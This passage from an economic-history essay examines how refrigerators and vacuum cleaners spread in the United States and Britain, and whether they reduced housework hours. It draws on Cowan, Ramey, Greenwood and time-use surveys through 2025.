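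The Authority's customers were not especially poor either. The median customer's family earned $125 to $150 a month, compared with $75 to $100 for all American families, and only about 5 percent of customers came from the poorest third. The typical contract covered a $162 appliance, with 15 percent down and about $5 a month for 30 months. Coppock estimates in *Organization and Operations of the Electric Home and Farm Authority* (1940) that participating utilities served only about one in eight of the country's household electricity customers. The scheme kept growing, and Living New Deal's *Electric Home and Farm Authority (1934)* records 91,011 contracts in the 1940 fiscal year, but these covered all kinds of appliances.

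The Federal Housing Administration's program was much larger, insuring about 1.45 million loans between 1934 and 1937. But Coppock says movable appliances were eligible only from May 1935 to April 1936, while Tobey says they were eligible until 1938. Coppock's account is probably more reliable because he was writing at the time and gives the exact months.

The dates are also evidence that government lending did not cause the take-off. Refrigerator ownership had tripled from its 1929 level by April 1933, before either program existed. The steepest price cut for which Tobey gives a figure came in 1932, the year before Roosevelt took office.

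The New Deal may have had larger indirect effects. Of 136 banks that answered a survey, 54 said the federal insurance had definitely helped bring them into consumer lending. Tobey also argues that the Tennessee Valley Authority forced manufacturers to produce cheaper models, but Coppock found that only a few manufacturers responded to the Electric Home and Farm Authority's requests for low-cost refrigerators.

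The government may have helped most by improving houses. Tobey's figures imply that the share of homes able to run a refrigerator rose from 39 percent in 1933 to 57 percent in 1940. About three-fifths of the money lent under the Federal Housing Administration's program paid for additions, alterations and repairs, though Coppock does not say how much went to wiring.

### Britain's later start

In 1953, 8 percent of the income units in the survey Scott and Pavlisa used owned a refrigerator and 10 percent owned a washing machine. Leaving out the secondary units, many of which shared a home with an owner, raises these figures to about 11 and 13 percent. The sample is unweighted, so it may not represent the whole population.

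In early 1951 the average electric refrigerator in Britain cost £72.50 and the average electric washing machine £44.20. Male manual workers earned an average of £8.01 a week, so the time price was about nine weeks of work for the refrigerator and five and a half for the washing machine. The table compares the refrigerator's time price in Britain and the United States. The American wage is a round figure for illustration, and the British wages are averages for male manual workers.

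| Country and year | Refrigerator price | Weekly wage | Time price | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1929 | $268 | $25 | 10.7 weeks | 5% |
| United States, 1940 | over $146 | $25 | over 5.8 weeks | 40–44% |
| Britain, 1951 | £72.50 | £8.01 | 9.1 weeks | 8% (1953 survey) |
| Britain, 1959 | £95–151 | £13.20 | 7.2–11.4 weeks | 15% (England and Wales) |

Ownership was low in both countries when a refrigerator cost around nine to eleven weeks' pay. In Britain, the price in weeks' pay did not clearly fall during the 1950s, and ownership grew slowly. These four rough observations suggest that affordability explains much of Britain's delay, but they can't establish the price at which ownership would start to rise quickly.

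Income was the strongest influence on ownership in 1953. Families with 10 percent more income were 0.9 percentage points more likely to own a refrigerator and 0.7 points more likely to own a washing machine. Housing mattered too. About 24 percent of homeowners had a refrigerator, whether or not they had a mortgage, compared with 6 percent of private renters and 3 percent of those in council or rent-free housing. Part of this gap remained after Scott and Pavlisa adjusted for income. Homeowners tended to have more modern houses and larger kitchens, with more room for a large appliance.

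### Taxes and credit controls

British governments made the price problem worse by taxing household appliances and restricting credit in order to hold down consumer spending and protect the pound's fixed exchange rate. From April 1951 to April 1958 the purchase tax on most appliances was between 50 and 66 percent of the wholesale price. It then ranged from 25 to 36 percent until 1973, when value added tax replaced it at a lower rate.

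British credit rules often required buyers to pay half the price upfront. In 1959 that meant at least £47.50 for a £95 refrigerator, or 3.6 weeks' wages. A typical customer of the American Electric Home and Farm Authority had paid only about $24, or roughly one week's wages at $25 a week. The British rules were also unpredictable, because the government changed purchase tax or credit controls 18 times between 1951 and 1965.

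American government investigators blamed these policies for Britain's low ownership of refrigerators and washing machines in 1959. Vacuum cleaners were nearly as common in British households as in American ones, so the British had no general dislike of appliances. Australia and Denmark both had about the same income per person as Britain, but 75 percent of Australian households had refrigerators, compared with only 23 percent of Danish households. Australia's hot summers must also have made refrigerators more useful there, so comparing it with Britain doesn't isolate the effect of tax.

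Refrigerator ownership grew faster in the 1960s than in the 1970s, although Scott and Pavlisa describe the 1970s, when taxes fell, as the period of faster adoption. Ownership rose from 14.6 percent in England and Wales in 1959 to 60.2 percent in the United Kingdom in 1969, or about 4.6 percentage points a year. It then rose by 3 points a year, to 96.1 percent in 1981. The later survey counted refrigerators provided by landlords, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Growth also tends to slow as ownership nears its ceiling.

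Refrigerator ownership in Britain grew rapidly in the 1960s, after the government halved purchase tax from 60 to 30 percent in April 1958. This fits the view that very high taxes had delayed growth, but most British homes had a refrigerator before the tax cuts of the 1970s. Governments could similarly delay the adoption of home robots with import duties, for example, or speed it up with subsidies for care at home.

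### Whose earnings mattered

Scott and Pavlisa also found that a wife's earnings predicted ownership about twice as strongly as her husband's. In the 1953 data, an extra £10 a year earned by the wife went with a 0.13 percentage point higher chance of owning a refrigerator, compared with 0.06 points for an extra £10 earned by the husband. For washing machines, the figures were 0.19 and 0.08.

They suggest this is because a wife's earnings reflected time she could no longer spend on housework. But the margins of error are wide enough that the difference between the spouses could be due to chance. The survey also can't show whether wives' jobs led families to buy appliances or the appliances made it easier for wives to take jobs.

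Another possibility is that earning more gave a wife more say over what the family bought. To test this, Scott and Pavlisa measured her bargaining power as the ratio of her earnings to her husband's. The ratio had no significant effect on ownership in 1953, although missing income data reduced the sample. They also found no effect using a similar measure on data from 1969 to 1981. In the later data, a wife's higher hourly pay did predict ownership of both appliances, which fits the idea that families bought them partly because her time had become more valuable.

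### Shopping and deliveries

The refrigerator saved time mainly by letting families keep fresh food longer and shop less often, rather than by doing any cooking, cleaning or washing. Scott and Pavlisa think this may have made British husbands more willing to pay for one, since many of them helped with the shopping and most families had only one car.

However, many households already had some of their food delivered. Wealthier British families could telephone a grocer and have a delivery boy bring the order by bicycle the same day, and milk deliveries covered the whole country. Tobey found that as many as four delivery people and peddlers a day called at each home in Riverside in the 1920s, bringing ice, milk, meat, fish, fruit and vegetables.

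This trade declined in the mid-1930s, partly because refrigerators let families do without frequent deliveries. More people also drove to the shops, and Tobey adds that so many unemployed people were begging from door to door that residents became suspicious of street sellers. As the deliveries disappeared, families had to choose their food in a shop and carry it home themselves.

This is shifted work, and the effect on a family's time depended on how it had shopped before. A family that replaced six 20-minute trips a week with one hour-long trip would save an hour. A family that had spent half an hour a week buying everything at the door would lose half an hour by switching to the weekly trip. Neither Tobey nor Scott and Pavlisa measured which change was more common, so the refrigerator's rapid spread is not evidence that it reduced total hours of housework.

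## The vacuum cleaner and rising standards of cleanliness

The vacuum cleaner reached about half of American homes by 1950 and about nine in ten by 1971. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued at length in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines changed women's work without giving them much free time, and carpet cleaning is one of her main examples.

### Ownership in the United States and Britain

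The first vacuum-cleaning systems were too big for a single household. Cowan's *Less Work For Mother?* (Invention & Technology) describes some as large motors and pumps built into apartment houses and hotels. Others were taken through the streets on horse-drawn carriages by owners who hoped to become professional housecleaners. Small electric motors then made a portable machine possible. The Hoover was on sale by 1908, and reasonably priced models were in the shops by 1910.

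Most American ownership figures come from the appliance trade. Jerome's *Mechanization in Industry* (1934) puts the number of users at 9.1 million in December 1930. The figures for 1946 to 1959 come from the magazine *Electrical Merchandising Week*, by way of *Statistical Tables Relating to the Diffusion of Well-Being, 1946-59* (1960). The 1971 figure has a weaker source, a table that pauluk (2004) copied from an unnamed book onto an electricians' forum. However, the book's figure for 1953 matches the trade magazine's figure for the end of 1952, so both probably belong to the same series. The table below starts with the 1920 figure from Econlife. Where a source gives only one of the two shares, the other is calculated from the number of households or the share with electricity.

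| Year | Share of homes with electricity | Share of all homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 26% | 9% |
| 1930 | 44% | 31% |
| 1946 | 49% | – |
| 1949 | 53% | 47% |
| 1959 | 73% | about 73% |
| 1971 | 92% | about 92% |

These figures show no clear take-off. Ownership rose about 2 percentage points a year in the 1920s, less than 1 point a year between 1930 and 1949, and about 2.5 points a year in the 1950s. The slow period includes the Depression years when refrigerators spread fastest.

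Vacuum cleaner ownership seems to have a ceiling of around 90 percent. In YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners*, 917 of 1,070 adults, or 86 percent, owned one. That survey counted adults rather than households, so it isn't evidence that ownership has fallen since 1971.

Early on, fewer rural homes than urban ones had vacuum cleaners, in large part because most rural homes lacked electricity. Jerome reports that in surveys for the General Federation of Women's Clubs in 1925–26, 34.6 percent of urban homes and 9.1 percent of rural ones had an electric vacuum cleaner. Only 28.5 percent of the rural homes had electricity, so about a third of those with electricity owned a vacuum cleaner.

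Income had an even stronger effect on vacuum cleaners than on refrigerators. In large Southern cities in 1935–36, according to Scott, 8 percent of families earning $750 to $1,000 a year had a vacuum cleaner, compared with 83 percent of those earning $5,000 to $7,500. For refrigerators, the figures were 16 and 68 percent.

Many of the richer Southern families had servants, which had discouraged them from buying washing machines but evidently not vacuum cleaners. This is probably because a laundress often took the clothes away to wash, whereas a maid cleaned in her employer's house and could use a machine there. Sugg Ryan's *The vacuum cleaner under the stairs* describes a 1920 advertisement for a Western Electric vacuum sweeper that showed a mistress with her maid and had the slogan "Another servant in the house". High ownership among the rich therefore doesn't mean that rich women did the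 vacuuming.

Britain started later than the United States but had nearly caught up by 1959. In 1939, no more than about 38 percent of homes with electricity in England and Wales had a vacuum cleaner. Sugg Ryan notes that electricity supplies still differed within the same town, so an appliance could become useless when its owner moved a few streets away. By 1959, according to Scott and Pavlisa, ownership was 70.5 percent in England and Wales and 73 percent in the United States. Refrigerator ownership was 14.6 percent in England and Wales and 98 percent in the United States. The taxes and credit rules that held back refrigerators seem to have mattered much less for the vacuum cleaner, which was the cheapest of the three appliances.

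### Cowan's argument

Before they had vacuum cleaners, families swept their carpets and, about twice a year, hauled the rugs outside and beat them. Beating rugs was heavy work, and several family members or hired helpers might share it.

Cowan argues that the vacuum cleaner first changed who did the cleaning. *What the history of the vacuum cleaner tells us about our attitudes* (Leszkiewicz, 2021) summarizes her argument that chores families had treated as a shared responsibility came to look like something one person could do with a machine. That person was usually the housewife, and husbands, children and hired helpers had less reason to take part.

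Because each cleaning was easier, families also began to clean more often. They vacuumed every week, and some did it every day. Many also had more to vacuum because they moved from a small apartment to a house or bought wall-to-wall carpet, especially in the 1950s. Housewives got more done in an hour but didn't necessarily work fewer hours.

Suppose, for example, that four people each spend four hours on the rugs twice a year. That is 32 hours of work a year, of which the housewife does eight. If she instead vacuums the rugs alone for half an hour a week, the family's total falls to 26 hours a year, but her own time more than triples.

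The example overstates the increase because it leaves out sweeping. If the housewife had also swept the carpets for 20 minutes a week, she would already have been spending about 25 hours a year on them. Her own time would hardly change when she bought the machine, while the family's total would fall by almost half.

Early vacuum cleaners did not save much effort. One home economist fitted a student with a device that measured energy use, and found that cleaning a carpet with a vacuum cleaner took more energy than sweeping it with a hard broom. But the vacuum cleaner did a better job, because much of the dirt a broom stirs up settles again nearby.

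Cowan distinguishes between richer and poorer homes. In richer homes, the housewife used a vacuum cleaner to do work that a maid had done with a broom. General Electric told buyers in 1918 that a vacuum cleaner was better than a maid because it would not quit, get drunk or demand higher wages. Poorer families had no maid to replace, and they gained a larger, cleaner home rather than free time.

Invention & Technology gives survey figures for laundry, but not for how often families cleaned their carpets. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing roughly ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Time spent on laundry rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 hours in 1964. This increase seems to conflict with the evidence that housewives spent less time on the care of clothing in the 1960s than in the 1920s, although that broader category may include mending.

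### Mokyr's addition: germs and nutrition

According to Ramey, the economic historian Joel Mokyr gave the name "Cowan Paradox" to the lack of a decline in housework while appliances were spreading. Mokyr argued in 2000 that the cause was housewives' greater knowledge of health. In the first half of the twentieth century, as homes acquired electricity, running water and appliances, many women became convinced that a clean house and nutritious meals would protect their families from illness, so they wanted more cleaning and better cooking than their mothers had.

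Higher standards of cleanliness, like extra loads of laundry, can use up the time that machines save. If machines double the amount of housework done per hour, and a housewife who has learned about germs wants twice as much done, her hours stay the same.

Cowan and Mokyr both say that standards rose, but they give different reasons. In Cowan's account, families cleaned more because machines made cleaning easier, so the increase should appear mainly in the chores that machines took over. If Mokyr is right, standards should also have risen in homes without machines, and most of all in chores that people connected with disease, which do not obviously include cleaning carpets.

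People also had social reasons to keep a clean house. Scott writes that health professionals, home economists and the media promoted cleanliness as healthy, but that it had also become a mark of respectability. Sugg Ryan criticizes Cowan and other historians for judging appliances mainly by how much labor they saved, when many women valued them as signs of a modern home. She cites a description of suburban British housewives who kept the vacuum cleaner in the cupboard under the stairs and preferred not to be seen using it. Neighbors who heard it could then assume that a servant was doing the cleaning.

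Standards may also depend on what else people could do with their time. Bowden and Offer (1994) argue in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* that appliances did not shorten domestic working hours until television began to take up much of people's time at home. On this view, a housewife with a spare hour and little else to do might clean something again, but would be less likely to if there was a program she wanted to watch.

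In all these accounts, higher standards use up the time saved only because a person still has to do the extra cleaning. A robot that could clean every day without supervision would let a family raise its standards without spending more time on housework.

### The loss of servants

The vacuum cleaner arrived just as servants were becoming scarce. Cowan reports that the number of Americans in household service fell from about 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew by about four million to 24.4 million. Cowan also reports that servants fell from 98.9 to 58.0 per thousand "persons" between 1900 and 1920, but the counts show that this must mean households. The 1900 figure is uncertain, because the estimate of one servant for every 15 households that year equals only 67 per thousand.

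Greenwood and colleagues suggest that appliances partly caused the decline in paid domestic work. Appliances can't explain much of the decline before 1920, when fewer than one family in ten had a vacuum cleaner or a washing machine. They may have mattered more later, but immigration restrictions in the 1920s also cut off a major source of servants.

There were too few servants for their loss to have a large effect on the average home. If each worked 60 hours a week, the decline in their number between 1900 and 1920 removed about two and a half hours of paid work per household per week. Housewives' average hours would have risen by only about that much even if they had taken over all of it. This calculation leaves out any laundresses and day cleaners missing from the count of servants.

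The effect could be much larger in homes that did have help. In the survey of 60 Pennsylvania families in 1912–14, housewives estimated that they spent 56 hours a week on housework, while hired help and other family members contributed another 46. These families were better off and had more children than average.

A housewife who lost her maid did not necessarily take over all the maid's work. Ramey cites diaries from the 1920s and 1930s that compare highly educated urban households with rural ones. Three-quarters of the urban households had hired help, and only a tenth of the rural households did. Counting everyone's time, the urban households spent 20 more hours a week on housework. They may have had bigger houses, but some of the extra work was probably optional, and a family could have dropped it when the maid left.

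Britain had far more servants for its size. About 2.13 million women worked in domestic service in 1911 and 1.85 million in 1921, when they still made up almost a third of the female workforce. Sugg Ryan explains that many young women preferred the better-paid jobs that opened up during the First World War, including jobs in factories that made household appliances. After the war, the government pushed some of these women back into service by tightening the rules on unemployment benefits. The lasting decline began in the mid-1930s, although the official figures may miss women who cleaned casually for a few hours.

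Paid help continued to decline after appliances became common. Scott and Pavlisa find that the share of British households paying for domestic help or childminding fell between 1963 and 1968, from 32.5 to 14.5 percent in the highest income quarter and from 19.2 to 5.4 percent in the lowest.

### Gershuny's finding on class

The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny used British diaries to compare women of different classes. According to Scott and Pavlisa's summary, middle-class women's housework rose substantially from the mid-1930s to the mid-1960s, which Gershuny attributed to servants becoming less available. Working-class women's unpaid work fell substantially between 1950 and the early 1970s, and the two groups' hours converged.

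A national average can hide changes like these. If a third of women are middle-class and do ten more hours of housework a week, while the other two-thirds do five fewer, the average doesn't change. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that appliances had made no difference.

The results fit Cowan's account of middle-class homes better than her account of poorer ones. If higher standards had used up all the time that machines saved, working-class women's hours would not have fallen. But the fall doesn't measure the effect of machines alone, because British women also began having fewer children after 1964 and more wives took paid jobs.

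### Which explanation fits best?

Housewives' hours could have stayed high because standards rose, because families lost their servants, or because husbands and children did less of the work. To separate these explanations, researchers would need diaries from everyone who worked in the same homes, including servants, before and after a machine arrived, along with a record of how often each chore was done. If standards had risen, even families that had never had servants would do chores more often. The loss of servants would raise the housewife's hours only in homes that had employed them. If her husband and children had left more of the work to her, her hours would rise as theirs fell.

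The early surveys fall well short of this, but they allow a rough judgment. There is good evidence that standards rose, though it is stronger for laundry than for carpets and doesn't show whether easier cleaning or new knowledge was the main cause. The loss of servants is a convincing explanation for the rise in middle-class women's hours of housework in Britain. In the United States, this explanation applies mainly to the better-off homes that had employed servants.

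The evidence that work moved from husbands to wives is the weakest. Ramey estimates that men aged 18 to 64 did about seven more hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, though the early figures for men rest on only a few studies. Cowan could still be right about particular chores, because a man who stopped beating rugs but started driving to the supermarket might do more housework overall.

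## Hours of housework in the United States since 1900

Economists disagree about whether housework fell much as appliances spread. Greenwood and colleagues say that the average American household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and laundry in 1900 and 18 in 1975. *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey 2009) finds that women aged 18 to 64 did only about six hours less home production a week in 1965 than in 1900. Men's hours increased, and the average for the whole population rose slightly over the century.

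| Hours a week | 1900 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues: core housework per household | 58 | – | 18 | – |
| Ramey: home production, all women aged 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| Ramey: home production, all men aged 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| Ramey: home production, everyone including children | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| Ramey: home production, married women without paid jobs | 58.0 | 51.8 | 43.5 | 44.6 |

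The number 58 appears twice in the 1900 column by coincidence, so Ramey's 58 doesn't confirm the other one. The first row counts the hours everyone in the household spent on three chores, while the last row counts the hours one group of women spent on all home production, including childcare and shopping.

The dispute is still open. Adamopoulou and colleagues repeated the fall from 58 to 18 hours in 2024, fifteen years after Ramey's article.

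### Where the 58 hours came from

Greenwood and colleagues took their series from a 1993 book by Stanley Lebergott, the economic historian whose electrification estimates appear earlier. Lebergott had written that early housewives spent over 40 hours a week preparing meals and clearing up, citing the Pennsylvania survey of 60 families in 1912–14. Ramey traced his figures to their sources and found that he had taken this one from the wrong table. That table gave the time everyone in the household spent on housework, including servants, which came to 102 hours a week. The housewives' own time, given in a table on the next page, came to 56 hours.

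Lebergott's other source was a 1904 book by the social reformer Charlotte Perkins Gilman. He cited it for a housewife's working day of 12 hours, six of them spent cooking. Gilman had assumed these numbers for a hypothetical example.

Greenwood and colleagues describe the 58 hours as a household total, but counting everyone's work in the Pennsylvania families would include paid help, which isn't home production. Paid help supplied much of the extra labor in these families, who were better off than average. In diaries from the 1920s, housewives spent 20 to 24 hours a week on food, about half of Lebergott's figure, and their husbands did only two or three hours of housework of any kind.

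The figure of 18 hours for 1975 also looks too low. In a footnote, Greenwood and colleagues cite a national survey from 1976 in which wives with jobs reported 20.2 hours of housework a week and wives without jobs reported 34.0. People tend to overestimate their usual hours when asked, and the survey may have defined housework more broadly. Still, an average of 18 hours for a whole household is hard to reconcile with 20 to 34 hours for the wife alone.

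Adamopoulou and colleagues quote a 1920 *Ladies' Home Journal* article promoting appliances, which said they could save a family of four 18.5 hours a week, less than half of 40 hours.

### Vanek's finding and Ramey's method

Better evidence comes from time diaries kept by thousands of women, most of them on farms, in studies funded under the Purnell Act of 1925. Each housewife recorded her activities around the clock for seven days. Apart from one small study that may have counted eating as housework, the studies' averages ranged from 47 to 56.5 hours of home production a week. The averages were about the same on farms as in towns, and they changed little from the 1920s to the 1950s.

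The sociologist Joann Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national diary survey from 1965. In her 1973 dissertation and a 1974 article in *Scientific American*, she reported that housewives spent slightly more time on housework in the mid-1960s than in the 1920s. Some economists dismissed this result because the early samples were not representative. One critic, Glen Cain, suggested that busy women would have been less likely to fill in a diary and that the farm wives who took part had higher status and fewer children than average.

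Ramey set out to correct for these differences. (On the first point, she cites evidence that busy people are actually more likely to respond.) She used a study of Oregon housewives from the mid-1920s by the home economist Maud Wilson. The individual diaries are lost, but Wilson published hundreds of tables that break down the results by type of family. From 25 groups containing 442 women, Ramey estimated this equation for a housewife's weekly hours:

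Hours = 44.08 + 1.86 × (number of children) + 16.90 (if the youngest is under one) + 6.94 (if the youngest is one to five) + 6.13 (if she did not go beyond elementary school)

She then put national averages into the equation. In 1900, married housewives had an average of 1.94 children, 13 percent had a baby under one, and 31 percent had a youngest child between one and five. About 95 percent had no more than an elementary education. The equation gives 44.1 + 3.6 + 2.2 + 2.2 + 5.8 = 57.9 hours, which matches Ramey's 58.0 apart from rounding. The same calculation for 1960 gives 52.5 hours.

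Nearly three-quarters of this decline comes from the education term, one of the weaker parts of the estimate. Ramey had no census data on schooling before 1940, so she assumed the 95 percent figure for 1900 and interpolated between 1900 and 1940.

The equation predicts hours only from children and education, so using it also means assuming that appliances made no difference. Ramey tested this assumption against the 1965 survey, in which married housewives averaged 51.8 hours, close to the 52.5 that the 1920s equation gives for 1960.

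She also ran the test in reverse, estimating an equation from the 1965 diaries and using it to predict the hours of Wilson's housewives in the 1920s. It predicted 51.8 hours a week, and the women had recorded 52.7. Housewives with the same number of children and the same education thus worked about as long in 1965 as in the 1920s, although those in 1965 were far more likely to have a refrigerator and a washing machine.

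Despite these test results, the machines could have saved time that higher standards or the loss of servants then used up. The tests also can't check the estimate for 1900, which is earlier than any of the diaries. In the 1965 equation, having only an elementary education adds just 1.5 hours, which could be due to chance. Putting the 1900 averages into that equation gives about 54 hours instead of 58. The decline in housewives' hours before 1960 might therefore have been closer to three hours than to Ramey's five and a half.

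Wilson's sample included only white women. To check whether this mattered, Ramey used a 1943 study of 80 white and 80 Black homemakers in small Mississippi towns, where both groups averaged about 53 hours. Her equation predicted 52 hours for the Black homemakers, most of whom had no water supply in the house.

### Surveys that reported longer days

Some surveys from the 1920s seem to contradict the diaries. The Department of Agriculture reported that farm women worked more than 11 hours a day, not counting Sundays. Its researchers asked when the day's work started and finished, then subtracted meals, reading and rest. Everything else counted as work, including telephone calls and chats with neighbors. Wilson's diaries give 9.7 hours a day for the same six days, including farm work. When Ramey applied the department's method to diary data, the result rose to 10.8 hours.

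The "Middletown" study of a small American city had a similar problem because it relied on wives' estimates of their usual housework instead of diaries. In 1924 these estimates averaged about 5.5 to 6 hours a weekday for meals and routine cleaning, while farm wives' diaries showed 3.8 hours a day. Researchers repeated the Middletown questions in 1978, and Ramey compared the results with national diaries from 1975. In the 1978 answers, 48 percent of working-class wives said they did at least four hours of housework a weekday, but only 23 percent of mothers without a college degree did that much in the diaries.

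### Men, employed women and children

Ramey's estimates for everyone else are less certain. She had no data for men before 1920, so she extended the three hours a week found in the 1920s back to 1900. Her figure for married women with jobs in the 1930s comes from 69 women in Rhode Island, who averaged 25 hours of home production.

Single women with jobs did about seven hours of housework a week in the early 1930s, compared with 17 in 1965. In the earlier period, more than 90 percent of them lived with relatives or in lodgings, where a mother or landlady did most of the work. When young women later moved into homes of their own, they took on some of this work.

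Ramey tested how much her assumptions affect the 1900 average for people aged 18 to 64. Doubling employed men's hours in 1900, giving single working women their 1965 hours, and treating unmarried housewives like married ones would together raise that average by 2.6 hours, from 24.7 to 27.3. The decline to 23.2 hours in 2005 would still be small, at 4.1 hours instead of 1.5.

The slight rise in the average for the whole population depends on counting children. Children do little housework, so the average rose as their share of the population fell from 40 to 25 percent. Ramey and Francis (2009) leave out children under 14 and find a small decline instead, from 22.8 hours in 1900 to 22.2 in 2005.

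### What changed inside the total

Housewives' total hours of housework barely changed between the 1920s and 1965, but they divided those hours differently among tasks. The table shows Ramey's figures for three groups with households of about the same size.

| Hours a week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and washing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
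| Clothing, including laundry and sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Cleaning and upkeep of the home | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Looking after children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| All home production | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Town housewives in 1965 spent eight fewer hours a week on food and clothing than those in the 1920s. They spent six more hours on shopping, travel and household management, and a little over one more on caring for people. Families were buying more of what they had once made at home, which meant more time spent shopping and paying bills.

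Time spent on cleaning hardly changed, even though vacuum cleaners spread from a small minority of homes to most. That fits the view that families used them to get cleaner floors or look after larger homes.

Most of the drop in clothing care probably came from ready-made clothes rather than the washing machine. Ramey's category includes sewing and mending as well as washing and ironing. In the figures Cowan cites, laundry alone took about six hours a week in both periods. If those figures are roughly comparable with Ramey's, sewing and mending fell from more than five hours a week to less than one.

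The women surveyed considered shopping and childcare to be work, and they did not see the shift from cooking to these tasks as an improvement. In both the 1920s and 1985, people said they liked cooking more than looking after children. They ranked household management about as low as laundry.

### The sharp fall after 1965

Women's home production fell by almost nine hours a week between 1965 and 1975, more than it had fallen in the previous 65 years. Men's rose by only one hour a week, so it did not offset the decline as it had in other periods.

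Part of the decline came from women taking paid jobs, since those with jobs do less housework. But this shift accounts for only one or two of the nine hours. Most of the decline was among women without jobs.

It's also unlikely that the survey changed in a way that produced the result. John Robinson was a leading investigator on both the 1965 and 1975 surveys and tried to keep the categories comparable. Smaller families and more education explain only about one hour of the decline among married housewives. After adjusting for both, Ramey still finds a fall of seven hours:

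| Task | Change, 1965–75, hours a week |
|---|---|
| Laundry and clothing care | −3.0 |
| Cooking and cleanup | −2.0 |
| Shopping, management and other | −1.6 |
| Cleaning | −0.5 |
| Childcare | no change |

Ramey suggests that frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester may have mattered more than washing machines and vacuum cleaners. She also mentions birth control pills and the women's movement, and leaves the question open.

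The pattern gives some support to the first explanation. Women saved the most time on laundry and cooking, where new products had made the work easier. Polyester clothes, for example, needed less ironing. If women had simply become less willing to do housework, we would expect the largest cuts to be in cleaning, which most people dislike and can easily put off.

Older kinds of appliance may also have contributed to the later fall in hours. Most homes had some kind of washer by 1965, but many families were still replacing wringer machines with automatics or buying their first dryer. An appliance's main effect on hours could therefore come decades after its take-off, once the machine can do most of the chore. This is only a plausible guess, because no one has directly measured how much each product contributed.

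### When cheaper machines reduce housework

Ramey uses a simple model to prove that cheaper machines can raise, lower or have no effect on hours of housework. A household gets satisfaction from goods it buys, goods it produces at home, and leisure. It produces the home goods, such as meals and clean clothes, with machinery *K* and hours of housework *H*:

Home output = [θ*K*^ρ + (1 − θ)*H*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

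Here θ measures how important machinery is, and ρ, which is always below one, measures how easily machinery can replace time. The elasticity of substitution is ε = 1/(1 − ρ).

Let *M* be hours of paid work, *w* the wage and *q* the cost of using a unit of machinery. Let μ and ν be the weights the household gives to bought goods and home-produced goods. The household's best choice then satisfies two equations:

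*K*/*H* = [θ/(1 − θ) × *w*/*q*]^ε

*M*/*H* = μ/ν + (1 + μ/ν) × [θ/(1 − θ)]^ε × (*w*/*q*)^(ε − 1)

When machines get cheaper, *w*/*q* rises, and by the first equation so does machinery per hour of housework. In the second equation *w*/*q* has the exponent ε − 1, so paid work rises relative to housework if the elasticity ε is above one and falls if it is below one.

For example, suppose a household works 80 hours a week, 60 paid and 20 at home, and that μ equals ν, θ is one half, and *w*/*q* starts at 1. If the cost of machinery then falls by three-quarters, *w*/*q* rises to 4, but total hours stay at 80 in this model.

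| Elasticity | Machinery per hour of housework | Paid hours per hour of housework | Housework per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises from 1 to 2 | falls from 3 to 2 | rises from 20 to 26.7 hours |
| 1 | rises from 1 to 4 | stays at 3 | stays at 20 hours |
| 2 | rises from 1 to 16 | rises from 3 to 9 | falls from 20 to 8 hours |

With a low elasticity, cheap machines lead the household to produce more at home, but a person still has to work with each machine. If the elasticity is high, the household uses machines in place of the person. The example exaggerates the increase at 0.5 because it starts with a household that spends as much on machinery as its housework time is worth. Real households spend far less on appliances, so in this model a low elasticity could raise their hours only slightly, while a high one could still reduce them a lot.

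Greenwood and colleagues prove much the same result, so the two sides agree on the theory but disagree about the size of the elasticity. Greenwood and colleagues cite estimates of 1.23 and 2.45, and use a value of about 1.5 in one version of their model. They warn that these estimates come from short-term economic fluctuations, not long-run trends. Ramey compares appliances, hours and prices from 1900 to 2005 and gets about 0.8, but she calls this "merely suggestive" because the statistical properties of the data are poor. Neither set of estimates is strong enough to settle whether the true value is above one.

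The main model in Greenwood and colleagues' paper isn't evidence that housework fell, because it assumes the fall. They assume that a home needs 58 hours of housework a week with the old technology and 18 with the new one, and then calculate how many more married women would take jobs. If the 58 is wrong, the model's estimate of the time freed for paid work is wrong too.

### Hours in 2025

The latest figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which asked about 6,100 people aged 15 and over what they had done the day before. The table shows weekly hours, converted from the daily averages in the bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities*.

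| Hours a week, 2025 | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and kitchen cleanup | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Interior cleaning | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Laundry | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| *Core housework, total of the above* | *8.5* | *5.5* | *11.3* |
| Household management | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Shopping and using services, with travel | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Caring for household members, with travel | 3.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
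| Caring for people in other households, with travel | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Lawn and garden care | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Women still do twice as much core housework as men, and more than three times as much laundry. The difference is much smaller for shopping, and men do more of the yard work. Ponce (2026) calculates from the same survey, in *The gender gap in household work narrowed more among married adults*, that the gap between married men and women in time spent on household activities shrank by 15 minutes a day between 2003–07 and 2021–25.

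We can roughly extend Ramey's series by adding up the 2025 categories, except pets, playing with children, and medical and personal appointments, which she also excludes. This gives about 25 hours a week for women, 17 for men and 21 for everyone aged 15 and over. In 2005 the figures for people aged 14 and over were 27.6, 16.4 and 22.2. Women's hours seem to have kept falling slowly, while men's have changed little.

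Small differences between these years may not mean much. The 2025 survey has no diaries for September 30 to November 11, because the federal government shut down. The population has also aged, and older people do more around the house. In 2025 people aged 65 and over spent 2.7 hours a day on household activities, compared with 43 minutes for those aged 15 to 19.

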